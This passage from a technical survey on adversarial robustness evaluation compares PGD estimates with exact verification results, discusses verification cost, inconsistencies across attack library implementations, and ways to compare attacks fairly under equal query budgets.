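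The next table converts the error rates of Tjeng and colleagues into percentages of images labeled correctly. The first four rows are networks with the same small convolutional design. Each was trained to minimize a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss at the budget used to test it. The fifth is a small adversarially trained network without convolutions. Budgets are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

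| Dataset and budget | No attack | PGD | True robust accuracy | PGD too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 3.09 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 9.76 |
| MNIST, 0.1, adversarially trained | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.86 | 51.77 | 49.80–50.16 | 1.61–1.97 |
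| CIFAR-10, 8/255, residual network | 27.07 | 23.48 | 22.40–22.71 | 0.77–1.08 |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD missed 11 percent of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example, and at 0.4 it missed 43 percent. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was much more likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example was almost as far away as the budget allowed. This is probably because only a small part of the permitted set then gives a wrong label.

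These gaps are for PGD as people used it in 2017, before AutoAttack existed. A modern ensemble would probably narrow them, but the table doesn't show by how much.

PGD can also misrank networks by robustness. *Binarized* networks restrict each weight and internal value to one of two levels. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compares several such networks trained with perturbations of different sizes. At one test budget, those trained with larger perturbations had higher verified accuracy but lower accuracy under PGD. Binarized networks may be an extreme case, since their two-level functions have no useful gradients of their own.

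### Why large models are harder to verify

Each unit that can switch doubles the number of cases, so 100 such units allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations. The solver can rule out many at once, but the time needed still rises steeply. The number of switching units matters more than the size of the network, as three of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks show at a budget of 0.1:

| Training | ReLUs | Units that can switch, on average | Seconds per image |
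|---|---|---|---|
| Provable limit, small network | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Provable limit, large network | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Adversarial, small network | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |

The third network has the same design as the first but took about 39 times as long to analyze. Training against a provable limit tends to make a network easy to analyze, while adversarial training doesn't. The program spent at most 20 minutes on each image, so it could only place the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy between 92.79 and 95.79 percent. This three-point range is much wider than most of the differences between AutoAttack and competing attacks.

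Even the first network took about ten hours on eight processors for the 10,000 test images. For the largest network in the study, with 107,496 units, verification reached the time limit on only 0.31 percent of images, but that network labeled only 27 percent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly. The models by Carmon, Engstrom and others in the previous section label 85 to 90 percent correctly. They are also adversarially trained, and that kind of training made verification slow on MNIST. The published attack results for these models come with no comparably tight lower bound, so nobody knows whether the best estimate is too high by 0.1 points or by five.

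### The same attack in different software

An evaluator has to know that the older attack ran properly before crediting a lower estimate to a new loss. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from six public libraries and the attack creators' own code. Each implementation could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They tested all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models as well. They used the default settings, with a few changes to fit the pass limit.

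Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. Under the $\ell_1$ norm on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9 percent on the index, while the version in the ART library scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starts, one in the original and five in ART. APGD had to repeat its search at several perturbation budgets to find the smallest that worked, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before ART's version reached the smaller budgets. With a higher limit on passes, ART's version might have done much better.

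Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm on ImageNet, the original version of APGD scored 39.1 percent, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97. The original used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used DLR. But the original scored 97.5 percent on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, so the choice of loss probably doesn't explain the whole 58-point gap.

On three CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the TorchAttacks library's version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never searched for adversarial examples. When Cinà and colleagues gave it one image at a time instead of a batch, it was among the best attacks, at about 98.5 percent. They also found five programming errors in other attacks, some of which caused crashes.

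By the index's formula, an attack that changes nothing should score zero, but the three failed runs scored between 56 and 62 percent. The lowest published scores may therefore be unreliable, although this doesn't affect the finding that implementations differ greatly.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the benchmark without adding experiments. It attributes unreliable comparisons to different models and measures, library code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal computation. It concludes that practitioners should audit an implementation before relying on it.

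### What a gain of a tenth of a point means

A gap of 58 percentage points on the index can't be converted into points of robust accuracy. But differences in software can clearly outweigh a gain of 0.1 points, or ten images out of 10,000. Differences in settings can too, as Mura and colleagues' tuning of FMN showed.

Suppose a paper reports a robust accuracy of 59.4 percent with a new loss and 59.5 percent with an old one. If the adversarial examples are valid, the model's true robust accuracy is at most 59.4 percent, even if the old attack ran badly, so the result is a useful new record for the model. Whether the result also shows that the new loss is better depends on how well the old attack ran and how many queries each attack used.

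### How to compare a new method fairly

Giving attacks the same number of queries is harder than giving them the same number of steps, because one step can need several passes through the model. In some versions of FAB and CW, for example, each step makes two backward passes. AttackBench handles this by wrapping the model in a query counter. When an attack reaches its limit, the counter returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack makes no further progress. The benchmark then keeps the best example found up to that point.

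A single limit can still favor one method, and publishing results at several limits makes this visible. In the $\ell_1$ results of Scionis and colleagues, the new ensembles gave a robust accuracy as low as AutoAttack's or lower on two of 13 test models with 4,000 queries per image, on seven with 8,000 and on ten with 12,000. AutoAttack averaged no more than 3,682 queries on any of these models. At roughly equal computation, then, AutoAttack usually did better, and the ensembles overtook it only with more.

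The comparison should also include the computation used for the search. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets don't include building the ensembles. For $\ell_\infty$, their pool has four attack variants, each with one standard run, nine targeted runs and five restarts. At 1,000 queries per run, this is 60,000 queries per image. For 17 models with 1,000 images each, the total is about a billion queries, the same number that 85 complete evaluations with the largest ensemble would use. This may be reasonable for an ensemble that hundreds of people reuse, but a search that starts again for every model, like A³'s, adds its full computation to each evaluation.

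Showing that a method works in general requires testing it on defenses and images that were not used in the search. The 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held out are adversarially trained, like the models they used to build the ensemble. They are a good test of whether the ensemble transfers to similar models, but not of whether it would work on a detector or a randomized defense.

Evaluators need to repeat a search with different random seeds because its result depends partly on chance, as the spread of A³'s results on adversarially trained models showed. They can get the tightest estimate for one model by counting every image broken in any run. When comparing two methods, they should average the runs or give both methods the same number of attempts.

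Finally, papers should list which images each attack broke. In both cases below, a new attack on 10,000 images lowers robust accuracy by 0.10 points compared with an old one.

| | Broken only by the new attack | Broken only by the old attack | Gain from replacing the old attack | Gain from running both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10 images | 0 images | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| Case 2 | 30 images | 20 images | 0.10 points | 0.30 points |

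If the two attacks were equally good and their differences were independent from image to image, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five, and a split of 10 to 0 about one time in 500. Case 1 is therefore better evidence that the new attack is stronger, but in case 2 the new attack adds more to an ensemble.

Such lists would also show whether combining CAA and AutoAE, which both leave 59.38 percent accuracy on Carmon's model, would lower that estimate further.
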